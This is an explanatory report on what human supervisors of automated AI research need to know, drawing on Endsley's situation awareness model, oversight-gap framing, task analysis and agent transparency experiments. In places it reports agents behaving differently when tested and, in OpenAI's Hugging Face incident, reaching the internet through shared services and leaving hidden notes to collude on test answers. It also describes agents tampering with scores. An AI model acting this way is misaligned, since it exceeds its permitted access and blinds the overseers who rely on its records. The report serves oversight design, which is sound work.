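# What human supervisors of automated AI research need to know: perception, comprehension and projection

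## What is situation awareness, and who needs it over automated AI research?

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening in a changing system, what it means and what will probably happen next. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, developed the idea largely around pilots, military commanders and others whose situation changes while they think. The people who run AI research are now in a similar position. At several frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, agents write most of the code and run a growing share of the experiments. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. A supervisor is a person with the authority to direct, approve, correct or stop that work. How well supervisors can use this authority depends on what they know.

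### Perception, comprehension and projection

The human factors engineer Mica Endsley wrote the usual definition of situation awareness in 1988. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people who work alongside AI, adopts her definition and divides it into three levels. Level 1 is the perception of "the elements in the environment" within certain limits of time and place. Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

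A driver on a wet motorway sees brake lights come on three cars ahead and reads 110 km/h on her speedometer, which is perception. She understands that the traffic is stopping and that her gap is too short for a wet road, which is comprehension. She expects to hit the car in front within seconds unless she brakes now, which is projection. A learner may see the same lights but not know how rain affects stopping distance. An experienced driver may understand this and still fail to foresee that the lorry behind her cannot stop.

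The National Academies committee cites a 2021 meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance, including studies of military operations and military aviation. That count excludes any studies that looked for the link and did not find it. Flying also differs greatly from research in that a pilot often learns within minutes whether a judgement was right, while a research team may wait months. The case for applying the concept to AI laboratories therefore rests mostly on the similarity of the jobs, since both require someone to make decisions about a system that keeps changing without them.

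Situation awareness in Endsley's sense, as applied to supervisors, is human knowledge. AI researchers use a similar term, "situational awareness", for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, for example that it is an AI model or that its current task is a test. The National Academies committee uses a related term, "AI self-awareness", for a system's ability to track its own performance and capabilities, and notes that the term does not imply consciousness. A model's situational awareness can undermine its supervisors', because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, leaving people who read the results with a false picture of it.

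### What agents do in AI research, and what people still do

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Agents now take part in all four, but more in some than in others.

An idea at the choosing stage might be a guess about how a model will behave on a new evaluation, a technique that could improve performance, or a possible cause of some odd behaviour. Agents can generate such ideas and help to rank them. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks and in some cases beat human experts. The experiment covered only a small part of the choosing stage, because somebody had already written down both ideas and picked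 the benchmark. People still decide which problems are worth solving, a judgement that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls research taste. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment very fast but still shows large gaps when it has to choose the goal.

Design means turning the idea into something a computer can run, which involves writing and debugging code and generating or collecting data. Agents have gone furthest at this stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were producing, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The person specifies the experiment and reviews the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review is now the constraint inside the company.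 Anthropic also runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change, as HotHardware notes, so one AI system often checks what another wrote.

A run is one execution of an experiment or training job. It can be as simple as starting the program, but for a large run researchers have to spread the work across many machines, watch for signs of failure and intervene while it is under way, often by rules of thumb. AI systems may help monitor and repair runs, but Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well they do it. By June 2026, agents at Anthropic could run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. A person who starts one agent may therefore be responsible for several, including some that the person never instructed.

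When results come in, AI systems chart them and pick out patterns across runs. People decide what the results show and whether they justify another experiment, and the work then returns to choosing ideas. Chan and colleagues expect that heavier use of AI could shift human effort towards verifying that agents designed and ran the experiments correctly. An automated research pipeline is one in which agents carry out several linked stages, from proposing an experiment to changing a model or its training.

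So people tend to keep control of the beginning and end of the process and delegate the middle. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar pattern in about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Few of these users were AI researchers, so the study is only suggestive for a frontier laboratory. Evidence from inside one is consistent with this pattern, however. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent several weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, and that staff there said research advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions.

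### The scale of the work in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype index, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, to measure the share of research that its models do. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. AL3 and AL4 matter most at present. In Anthropic's wording, quoted in Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, which means that it does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 AI "leads", which means that it can complete "most of the task end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while a human supervises.

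By that measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above, so humans still closely directed well over half of everything Anthropic measured. No measured area had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at this level an AI system would find a problem, work out what to do about it, build and test a solution, and deploy it, all without people. The August figure appears to be the latest Anthropic has published.

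"Leads" only describes how a task gets done once somebody has asked for it, and a person still writes the prompt. The number is also uncertain, because Anthropic built it from internal work records such as Slack messages and notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. But even if the number is only roughly right, the shift from AL3 to AL4 matters for awareness. A researcher who directs an agent closely learns what is going on by directing it, while one who writes a single prompt and comes back to a finished task learns very little along the way and has to get that knowledge afterwards from logs, summaries or questions.

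The number of agents makes this harder. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Nobody can follow that many individually. The National Academies committee describes people in this position as "on the loop", meaning that nobody expects them to catch an error before it happens, but they may be able to switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards.

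Figures for working time give a similar impression. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that agents began working more hours than people in March 2026, and that by August the interactive agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees. OpenAI has reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The two companies measure different things, so their ratios can't be used to rank them, and each company was reporting on itself.

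Anthropic's figures also suggest that agents often wait for their supervisors rather than outrun them. According to Business Today, agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This waiting shows that human attention is in short supply, as does the growth of what the company calls meta-work (setting up, directing and supervising AI systems), which rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A laboratory can relieve the shortage by finding more human attention or, more cheaply, by letting agents proceed without asking.

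METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on internal data and staff interviews. Its main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with considerable uncertainty. In informal Slack polls, staff had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because faster individual work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

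Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes a filing for Anthropic's share offering, which warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Within days, in the version of 10 November, Anthropic treated the threshold as already reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relies on Gizmodo's reporting. The threshold corresponds to a doubling of the baseline pace, but the policy lets the company act on acceleration that it only expects, so the filing doesn't prove that the pace has doubled. Supervisors at Anthropic should still plan for a system that changes faster than the one they learned on.

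### Five kinds of supervisor

At a frontier laboratory, authority to oversee automated AI research is spread across people who make quite different decisions, some hourly and others a few times a year.

| Supervisor | Decides | Needs to know, above all |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who directs agents | What to ask for, when to interrupt, whether to accept the result | What each agent is doing, and whether its code tests the question it was meant to test |
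| Research lead | Which lines of work get people and computing power, and which to drop | Why these experiments won out over others, and what the results add up to across projects |
| Safety or security team | Whether to block an action, withdraw a permission or raise an alarm | What agents can reach, what they have tried to do, and whether several small oddities belong together |
| Company leadership | Whether to train, release or pause, and how to divide resources | What abilities the research is leading to, and how far the safeguards can be trusted |
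| Embedded outside evaluator | Whether the company's account holds up, and what to report | The evidence behind the company's claims, and what the company has held back |

Endsley's work on teams explains why all this should not be pooled. She defines a team's situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their own responsibilities require. The National Academies committee concludes that information does no good if one member has it but the member who needs it does not. For example, a researcher may know that an agent swapped the test data without reporting it, while the research lead who is about to scale up the method is unaware of it. Sending everything to everybody overloads people, and the committee instead recommends displays that fit each role. Human factors researchers have systematic methods for working out what a given role needs to know.

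Anthropic's safety team, for example, relies almost entirely on software to select what it sees. Mint reports that one of the company's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to humans.

Leaders work from aggregate figures, such as how computing power is divided. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, or about 12% counting only AI-driven research. Raj notes Anthropic's caution that compute is an imperfect measure of how much attention a laboratory gives to safety, since safety research can take a lot of time without needing much compute. An executive who knows the percentage knows something about the present state but still needs someone to say whether it is enough.

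The embedded evaluator is a supervisor only in a loose sense. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so that they can verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. None of these tasks gives them the power to stop a run. Such evaluators also join late and from outside, often with their own vocabulary and with limits on what they may see. The National Academies committee lists these conditions among those that damage situation awareness in ad hoc teams.

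METR's work at Anthropic was separate from the embedding plan, but it suggests what an outsider can add. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other internal data, so the two sides probably differed more in how they read the evidence than in what facts they had. The public has less to go on, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for assessing acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's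 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his defence in full.

### Oversight and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight as having both a knowledge component and an action component. A person or organisation has oversight of AI research and development to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors.

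The quantity they care about most is the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Demand is how much oversight the research process needs. The gap is demand minus the oversight achieved, not demand minus oversight capacity. Capacity is the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools that make oversight possible, and a laboratory can leave it unused because of cost or negligence. Suppose 1,000 code changes a week need a careful human reading. Reviewers could read 600, but deadlines leave them time for only 400, so the gap is 1,000 minus 400, or 600 changes. Hiring more reviewers would raise capacity but would not narrow the gap if the deadlines stayed the same.

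Real oversight can't be measured in such simple units. People also disagree about how much oversight a laboratory should have, since it costs money and can slow research down. Chan and colleagues avoid this disagreement by asking only whether demand for oversight is rising or falling. Their framework can therefore help show that a gap is widening, but it gives no threshold at which the gap becomes unacceptable.

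Automation can widen or narrow the oversight gap. Agents leave extensive logs and written reasoning, which makes their work easier to audit than a colleague's, and they can be monitored continuously, which people would not tolerate. Agents that take over routine coding give researchers more time for checking, and better models may make fewer mistakes. But agents also produce more experiments and code per week than people do, and some of their results may be hard for a human to follow. Researchers who stop doing the work by hand may lose the detailed knowledge of the codebase that they need to spot errors. If progress speeds up, each decision to train the next model also matters more. Chan and colleagues caution that a company may use the time researchers save to make models more capable, which raises the demand for oversight again.

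Most of Anthropic's published figures concern demand: more agents, more hours, more code and a faster pace. They are much less informative about how well anyone understands the work. Situation awareness corresponds to the understanding in Chan and colleagues' definition of oversight, and it makes control "informed". A researcher who approves code without reading it has control without awareness, while an outside evaluator may understand a project thoroughly but be able only to write a report. Endsley's third level also requires projection, which the definition of oversight does not spell out. A supervisor may understand today's experiments well and still have no idea what kind of model they will produce, and the decision to let the research continue depends partly on that.

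## How can the information a supervisor needs be worked out?

A laboratory can judge whether its supervisors know enough only after someone has written down what they need to know. An awareness requirement is something a supervisor needs to know to make a particular decision well. Human factors researchers have written such requirements for fighter pilots and air traffic controllers since the early 1990s, using a method called goal-directed task analysis. The analyst starts with a person's goals and works out what that person needs to know to achieve them, regardless of what the screens currently show.

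### Goal-directed task analysis

Endsley's *Determining SA Requirements* describes the method as a form of cognitive task analysis, a study of the thinking that a job requires. The analyst identifies the goals a person must accomplish, then the decisions each goal involves, then the information each decision needs. Haffaci (2021), who applied the method to ship pilotage, contrasts it with ordinary task analysis, which records what the pilot does. The difference matters for automated work because a supervisor may do very little that an observer could record. A research lead's visible work in a morning might consist of reading a dashboard and clicking "approve" twice.

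One published model is *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1994), which sets out what controllers need to know while they guide aircraft between airports. Endsley and Rodgers began with an existing catalogue of controllers' tasks, which gave them a first list of goals and possible information needs. They then interviewed eight controllers who worked as instructors at the Federal Aviation Administration's academy in Oklahoma City and had an average of 6.2 years of fully qualified experience. Each controller first watched a re-creation of one or two real incidents to prompt their memory, then spent an hour and a half talking through one or more major tasks. The interviewers asked about goals, decisions and how controllers combined information to reach a judgement.

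The researchers built a tree from the answers. Flight safety is at the top, and beneath it are three main goals: avoiding conflicts, providing flight service, and handling disturbances such as storms and equipment failures. These goals branch into subgoals, each with questions the controller must answer. One subgoal is to assess the separation between aircraft, and one of its questions is whether their vertical separation meets the limit. The controller has to perceive each aircraft's altitude and its rate of climb or descent. They then have to comprehend how far apart the aircraft are, how that distance compares with the limit, and how accurate the altitude readings are. Finally, they have to project how far apart the aircraft will be further along their routes.

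To check the tree, Endsley and Rodgers brought each controller back for a second session of the same length, in which the controller corrected the part based on the first. Experts tend to generalise when they describe their own work, so the researchers also reviewed seven taped simulations, each about half an hour long, together with interviews about what the controllers had been thinking. After all eight controllers had reviewed a draft of the whole analysis, the researchers removed facts that rarely change, such as the number of airports, and facts about the controller rather than the situation, such as fatigue.

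The finished list gives as much space to comprehension and projection as to raw data, and the record of errors suggests that this was right. Endsley and Rodgers cite an earlier study of controllers' operational errors by Rodgers and Nye. It found that 14% of the errors involved misidentifying information on the radar display, while 47% involved using displayed data inappropriately, a failure that came after the data was on the screen. Some errors involved both.

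Endsley and Rodgers also describe a near collision between two airliners, a DC-10 and an L-1011. The controller had recognised the possible conflict, but became absorbed in secondary tasks and did not mention it to the colleague who took over. One pilot avoided a collision at the last minute with a manoeuvre that injured 24 people. They conclude that controllers need at least some awareness of every element at all times, if only to notice when a minor one becomes urgent.

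The list records what controllers would ideally like to know, including information that no existing system could provide. Ignoring the available technology in this way is useful in a laboratory, because an analysis that began with the current dashboard would mostly describe what it already shows. But the method does not rank goals or deal with information overload, so the ideal list alone does not help a busy supervisor decide what to leave out.

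Analysts also have some freedom in how they draw the tree. In *Goal Directed Task Analysis* (2024), an online discussion among human factors specialists, a practitioner reported finding no details in the literature of how others had turned their interviews into a hierarchy. Endsley (2024) replied that her team drafts parts of the tree early and uses each later interview to restructure it and fill gaps, since experts focus on different goals. Two competent analysts could therefore produce different trees for the same job, which is a good reason to let the people who do the job correct the draft.

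### What an AI system should disclose

Goal-directed task analysis does not identify where a supervisor's knowledge comes from. In automated research, much of it has to come from the agents. Two frameworks use the levels of situation awareness to specify what an AI system should disclose.

Explainable AI research tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. In the framework that Sanneman and Shah (2022) present in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, a designer first works out what the user needs to know, using goal-directed task analysis or a similar method, and then picks explanations that supply it. Explanations for perception cover what the system did or is doing. Explanations for comprehension cover why it did so and what this means for its goals. Explanations for projection cover what the system will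 do next, what it would do in a similar case, and what would have to change for the outcome to be different.

Suppose an agent drops a batch of maths problems from a training experiment. For perception, the supervisor needs to know which problems it dropped and when. For comprehension, she needs to know why, and probably why it dropped this batch rather than another. Sanneman and Shah draw here on Tim Miller's finding that people who ask "why" usually have an alternative in mind, which he calls a foil. For projection, she may reason backwards and ask what would have made the agent keep the batch, or forwards and ask what it will do with similar problems next week.

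Sanneman and Shah stress that knowledge of the AI is only part of a person's situation awareness. A research lead could know what every agent was doing and still not know that another team planned to copy her recipe on Monday.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen et al., 2018) describes an agent transparency model developed largely for military work with robots and planning software. The model starts from the agent and divides the information it shows into three levels. At level 1, the agent shows its current state, goals and plans. At level 2, it shows its reasoning and the constraints it is working under. At level 3, it shows what it predicts will happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is.

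When an agent shows the constraints it is working under, people can correct them. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent reports that its plan takes three constraints into account, and the operator tells it to ignore one because of something the agent doesn't know. In a laboratory, an agent might keep its experiments short because of a computing quota that was lifted last week. Its supervisor would see the short experiments but might never guess the reason. The 2018 version of the model therefore includes two-way transparency, in which people also tell the agent about their goals and reasoning.

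The frameworks assign some items to different levels. Chen and colleagues put an agent's goals at level 1, while Sanneman and Shah, who use goals to explain the agent's actions, put them at level 2. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) uses level 1 for explanations of the current state of the world, whereas Sanneman and Shah use it for the AI system's own inputs and actions. The level matters little to a supervisor as long as she gets the information, but the inconsistency makes experiments harder for researchers to compare, because two that both report on "level 2 information" may have shown people different things.

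### What experiments on disclosure found

Most of the experimental evidence concerns Chen and colleagues' model. In one simulation, participants watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each participant used four displays. The first showed only level 1 information, the second added the robot's reasoning, the third its predictions, and the fourth its uncertainty. Participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better with all three levels than with only the first two. The display accounted for about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores (eta squared = 0.061) and about 10% of the variation in trust scores (0.097). Workload did not differ between displays, and adding uncertainty brought no further benefit.

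Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested an agent that was sometimes wrong. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and the agent recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of disclosure. In three of every eight, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants performed best with the most disclosure. According to Chen and colleagues, they were also best at accepting the agent's good advice and rejecting its bad advice, and neither workload nor response time rose. Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different interface and again found the best performance at the highest level of disclosure, but participants took longer to respond.

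Those participants were college students, but similar results have come from people with relevant professional experience. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that steers ships away from collisions. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload.

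Two experiments with an agent called RoboLeader found that giving supervisors more information can worsen their decisions. Participants guided a convoy while the agent recommended changes of route. One group got only the recommendation, a second also got a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third got the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour. In the first experiment, where participants knew little about the alternative route, those who got the reason without the age chose routes better and were less likely to accept the agent's recommendations uncritically. Those who also got the age did about as badly as those who got no reason, and both groups reported more trust in the agent. Chen and colleagues suspect that the age was hard to interpret, since an hour-old fog report could mean that the fog had cleared or thickened.

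In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons no longer helped much. The reasons seemed to make things worse for people who described themselves as prone to complacency.

These results support telling supervisors an agent's reasons and predictions, but give little support to the idea that more detail is always better. The evidence applies only partly to research laboratories, because participants dealt with one agent or planner at a time, on missions with a clear right answer. In the vehicle studies, the experimenters also decided what a simulated agent would disclose, whereas a research agent writes its own account of its reasoning, and that account may be wrong. Even one extra minute spent reading a fuller account of each experiment would add three hours and twenty minutes to the week of a person who oversees 200 experiments.

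### An invented example: 40 agents and one recipe

No one appears to have published a goal-directed task analysis of supervising automated AI research. The example below is invented to show what a first draft might contain.

A research lead supervises 40 agents that run 200 small training experiments a week to improve a model's reinforcement-learning recipe. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The recipe is the full set of choices behind this process, including the tasks, the grading code and the training settings. Once a week the lead approves one change to the main recipe, which other teams then use.

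The supervisor's overall goal is to make the model better at what the laboratory wants without making it worse in ways nobody notices. She has four subgoals, each of which leads to a decision: to use computing power on experiments the team can learn from, to believe only true results, to keep the main recipe sound, and to continue the programme only while it is worth its costs and risks.

| Decision | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
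|---|---|---|---|
| Let a run continue | Which experiment it is, which agent started it, how far it has got, and any errors or unexpected access to files or networks | Whether an odd reading is a fault, a finding or an agent tampering with the score | Whether the run will still answer its question, and what the agent will try if it fails |
| Accept a result | The score, the baseline, the number of repeats and the number of variants tried | Whether chance could explain the gain, and whether the score still measures what the lead wants | Whether the gain will hold for a larger model and for other tasks |
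| Merge a change into the main recipe | What exactly will change, which results support it, and who or what reviewed it | Why this change won over the alternatives, and what behaviour it rewards | How a model trained on the new recipe will behave, and which later work will depend on it |
| Stop the programme | Spending, pace and incidents so far, and what is still running | Whether separate oddities have a common cause, and whether the lead still understands the recipe | What kind of model the programme will produce if it continues, and what stopping it now would leave unfinished |

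A dashboard designed around single runs would leave out some of these items, such as the number of variants tried. Suppose the team accepts a gain as real if chance alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time. If none of the week's 200 experiments made a real difference, about ten would still pass (200 × 0.05 = 10). A lead who saw only those ten would see accurate charts but couldn't tell that the gains were due to chance.

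An analyst can use lists from other fields to find what a draft has missed. The National Academies committee recommends research on people's awareness of an AI system's status, assignments, goals and projected actions, the validity of its data, its confidence, and its ability to perform its task. The table above leaves out ability, so the analyst would add it on the next pass. An agent that is reliable at adjusting training settings may be poor at writing a grader, and a lead deciding whether to accept a result should know which job the agent was doing.

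The table is also too long for one person to apply to every run. If the lead spent a 40-hour week on nothing else, she would have 12 minutes for each of the 200 runs. So after the analysis, somebody has to decide which items she needs for every run, which she needs only for the weekly merge, and which can stay in a log until she asks for them. Endsley and Rodgers' point about minor elements suggests that she should at least know enough about every run to notice when it starts to matter.

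To turn the invented table into a real analysis, a laboratory would need to interview people who do this job, and very few have done it for long. Endsley and Rodgers could draw on controllers with years of practice and on an existing catalogue of their tasks. Other researchers have studied jobs with no such history. *Using Cognitive Task Analysis to Define Human Interface Requirements for First-of-A-Kind Systems* deals with advanced process control plants that had no close existing equivalent, and its technique starts by formally breaking down goals and the means of achieving them. Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, used earlier studies to identify the key decisions that pilots of the US Army's future rotorcraft will probably face. Nasser-Dine's thesis, *A Systematic Method to Perform Goal Directed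 Task Analysis*, takes the method beyond vehicles and control rooms and applies it to enterprise architecture, the planning of an organisation's processes and computer systems.

An interviewer could use the agents' logs to replay a week in which a bad change nearly went into the recipe, and ask the lead at each point what she knew and what she wished she had known. The analysis would need regular revision because the agents' share of the work can grow quickly. Another reason to begin with the goals and decisions is that they should go out of date more slowly than the tools.

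### Is situation awareness a sound construct?

Some human factors researchers doubt that the concept of situation awareness can be relied on this heavily. John Flach warned in 1995 that people were using it in circular reasoning. For example, an investigator explains a pilot's mistake by saying that he had lost situation awareness, then cites the mistake as evidence that he had lost it. Flach accepted the term as a name for something worth studying but objected to treating it as a cause.

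In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called situation awareness and complacency "folk models", terms that sound familiar enough to pass for explanations. They argued that such terms are very hard to prove wrong because they replace one broad label with another instead of breaking it down into specific things that can be measured. Dekker has also argued that investigators judge awareness with hindsight, listing the facts that turned out to matter and then faulting people for not having attended to them at the time.

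A related complaint is that the three levels reduce understanding to a list of items in somebody's head. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) is broadly favourable to the concept but calls Endsley's model "cartesian", because it seems to require a stable, detailed inner picture built in separate steps. On this view, a supervisor could correctly answer a question about every cell in the table and still have no sense of where the programme was going.

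Endsley's main reply to the charge of circularity is that researchers can measure awareness without looking at performance. They pause a simulation, ask people about the situation and compare the answers with its true state. This can show that someone with poor awareness performed well by luck, or that someone who understood everything acted badly. Endsley and Rodgers had already distinguished awareness from performance in 1994, noting that an inexperienced controller may see accurately what is happening but not know what to do about it. Endsley answered the complaint about lists in *Situation awareness misconceptions and misunderstandings* (2015), where she argued that the levels are not a fixed sequence of steps. People's existing understanding and goals guide what they look at next, and comprehension in her model means grasping what the facts imply for those goals.

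Endsley's reply to the charge of circularity works well when a true answer exists at the time of asking, as it always does in a flight simulator. In a laboratory, the logs can show how many runs are in progress and what an agent changed. But nobody may yet know why a new training method works, or what kind of model the programme will produce in six months, so there is nothing to check the supervisor's answer against. The reply is therefore strongest for perception and weakest for the long-range projection that leaders need most. The complaint about lists is also still partly valid, since even a good list can't guarantee that a person will connect the items on it.

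Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed a different account in 2006, called distributed situation awareness. In their view, both people and machines hold awareness, and one can make up for gaps in another's. No individual has to know everything, as long as the right information reaches the person or machine that needs it in time. This account describes a pipeline of 40 agents better than one based on a single well-informed mind, but it is less help to the person who approves the weekly change. If the agents don't pass on a crucial fact, she will approve the change without it, and if they report it wrongly, she may have no other source.

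A laboratory can write requirements without settling this dispute, but it has to avoid using "situation awareness" as the requirement itself. "The research lead shall maintain situation awareness of all experiments" has the fault that Dekker and Hollnagel describe. A better version would be "Before merging a change, the research lead can say how many variants the agents tried, why this one won, and what result would make her reverse it." This names a person, a decision and specific knowledge, so after a bad merge an investigator could find out which piece of that knowledge was missing.

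The requirement has to fit the person as well as the job. Van Doorn, Rusak and Horvath, in *A situation awareness analysis scheme to identify deficiencies of complex man-machine interactions*, treat the awareness somebody needs as a subset of the information required for the job, and as dependent on the system and the individual as well as on goals and tasks. A lead who wrote the original grader may need only a summary of a change to it, while her replacement may need to read the code. Where nobody knows the true answer, the supervisor can't be required to be right, but she can be required to give a forecast, explain her reasons for it and state how confident she is.

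## What must a supervisor perceive about the experiments that are running?

A supervisor first needs a complete list of the runs and agents she is responsible for, because she cannot judge an experiment that she does not know is running. For each entry, she needs to know who or what started it, what it is for, and which code, data and computing power it uses. She also needs to know what it is allowed to do, what it can access, which other agents it exchanges messages with, and whether it is working, failing or long overdue.

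Most of this is routine record-keeping, and a laboratory probably already stores much of it for other purposes, such as billing. But the records are spread across separate systems, each with its own gaps.

| What she needs to know | Record that could supply it | How the record can be incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Which runs and agents exist | The job list of the cluster (the shared pool of machines) and the agent platform's session list | Agents on a laptop or a rented machine appear in neither |
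| Who or what started each | The account name and the identifier of the parent session | An agent may work under a person's account, so the log names the person |
| Its goal | The prompt or work ticket | The agent may change course, or pass a shortened version to another agent |
| Its code version and data | The identifier of the saved code and a fingerprint of the dataset | The agent may edit the code after saving it, or filter the data while loading it |
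| Its compute | The cluster's usage records | They show how much a job used but not what for |
| Its permissions and network reach | A permission list, access settings and connection logs | Staff grant exceptions, and agents can find indirect routes |
| Its messages to other agents | The log of the official messaging tool | Agents can leave notes for each other elsewhere |
| Its status, failures and age | The job's status, error log and start time | A "running" job may be stuck, and an agent may overwrite a failed attempt |

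### Where the records fall short

Delegation makes it hard to tell who started a run. Suppose the lead in the invented example, who supervises 40 agents and 200 runs a week, asks one agent to compare two graders. That agent gives half the work to a second agent, which launches 12 runs under the lead's account. The cluster's log lists the lead as the owner of all 12, though she doesn't know about them. To trace them, she needs an identifier that links each agent to the one that called it, and the first agent to a person's request.

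Chan and colleagues propose that each company keep a list of what its AI systems are permitted to do. For each type of action, such as changing production code, starting a training run or opening sensitive data, the list would give the level of human approval an agent needs by default and any notable exceptions. They warn that practice may differ from the list, because staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much thought. An entry such as "agents may start training runs" can also be too broad to help, because it covers both a ten-minute test and a month-long run on thousands of chips.

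An agent may be able to reach more than anyone has permitted. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) concerns an attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' workloads had no direct internet access, but they could reach and exploit shared services that provided a route to the internet. A supervisor who checked only the workloads' own network settings would have believed they were isolated.

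Logs of messages between agents can also be incomplete. OpenAI provides an official tool for its models to work together, and a log of that tool would show every message sent through it but none left elsewhere. The August report describes rare cases in training where agents left notes in shared infrastructure and other agents found them and started to collaborate. In the report's hypothetical illustration, an agent writes an answer to one test question, and a request for the answer to another, into a web address on a shared page. So a supervisor also needs a record of what agents write anywhere other agents can read.

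A supervisor can look for missing entries by comparing records that different systems keep independently. Suppose the cluster's billing records show that the lead's programme used 10,000 chip-hours in a week, but the runs on her list account for only 9,400. Somebody then has to explain the other 600. This comparison would catch a large unlisted run but could easily miss a small one. Chan and colleagues think that frontier companies probably already track compute meticulously, for cost control and planning, and suggest that a classifier could tag each job on the cluster with its purpose.

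OpenAI's search shows how hard it is to get a complete list. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the family of research models behind the attack were shut down. But the search had missed one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from that family, which had seen little traffic, and the company shut it down on 29 July.

A further problem for outside evaluators is that the company may decide which part of the list they see. METR (2026), which investigated the same incident, notes that OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and that virtually all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. METR could study those transcripts closely, but could learn little from them about what agents had been doing in May.

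### What is on record and what people have noticed

Even a perfect log gives a supervisor no situation awareness until she learns what it contains. Suppose an agent opens a file of test answers on Tuesday, and the access log records this within a second. If the supervisor merges the agent's change on Thursday but doesn't read the log until Friday, she makes her decision without knowing that the agent opened the file.

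Software that picks out the important entry does not by itself ensure that a supervisor notices it or acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, about two weeks before the breach, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

The remedy depends on where the information stopped. If no record exists, the laboratory has to start keeping one. If a record exists but nobody opens it, more logging will probably make matters worse by giving people more to search through. If an engineer noticed the problem but the lead never heard about it, the laboratory has to change who receives which information. A checklist that covers only whether the laboratory logs an event would miss the last two failures.

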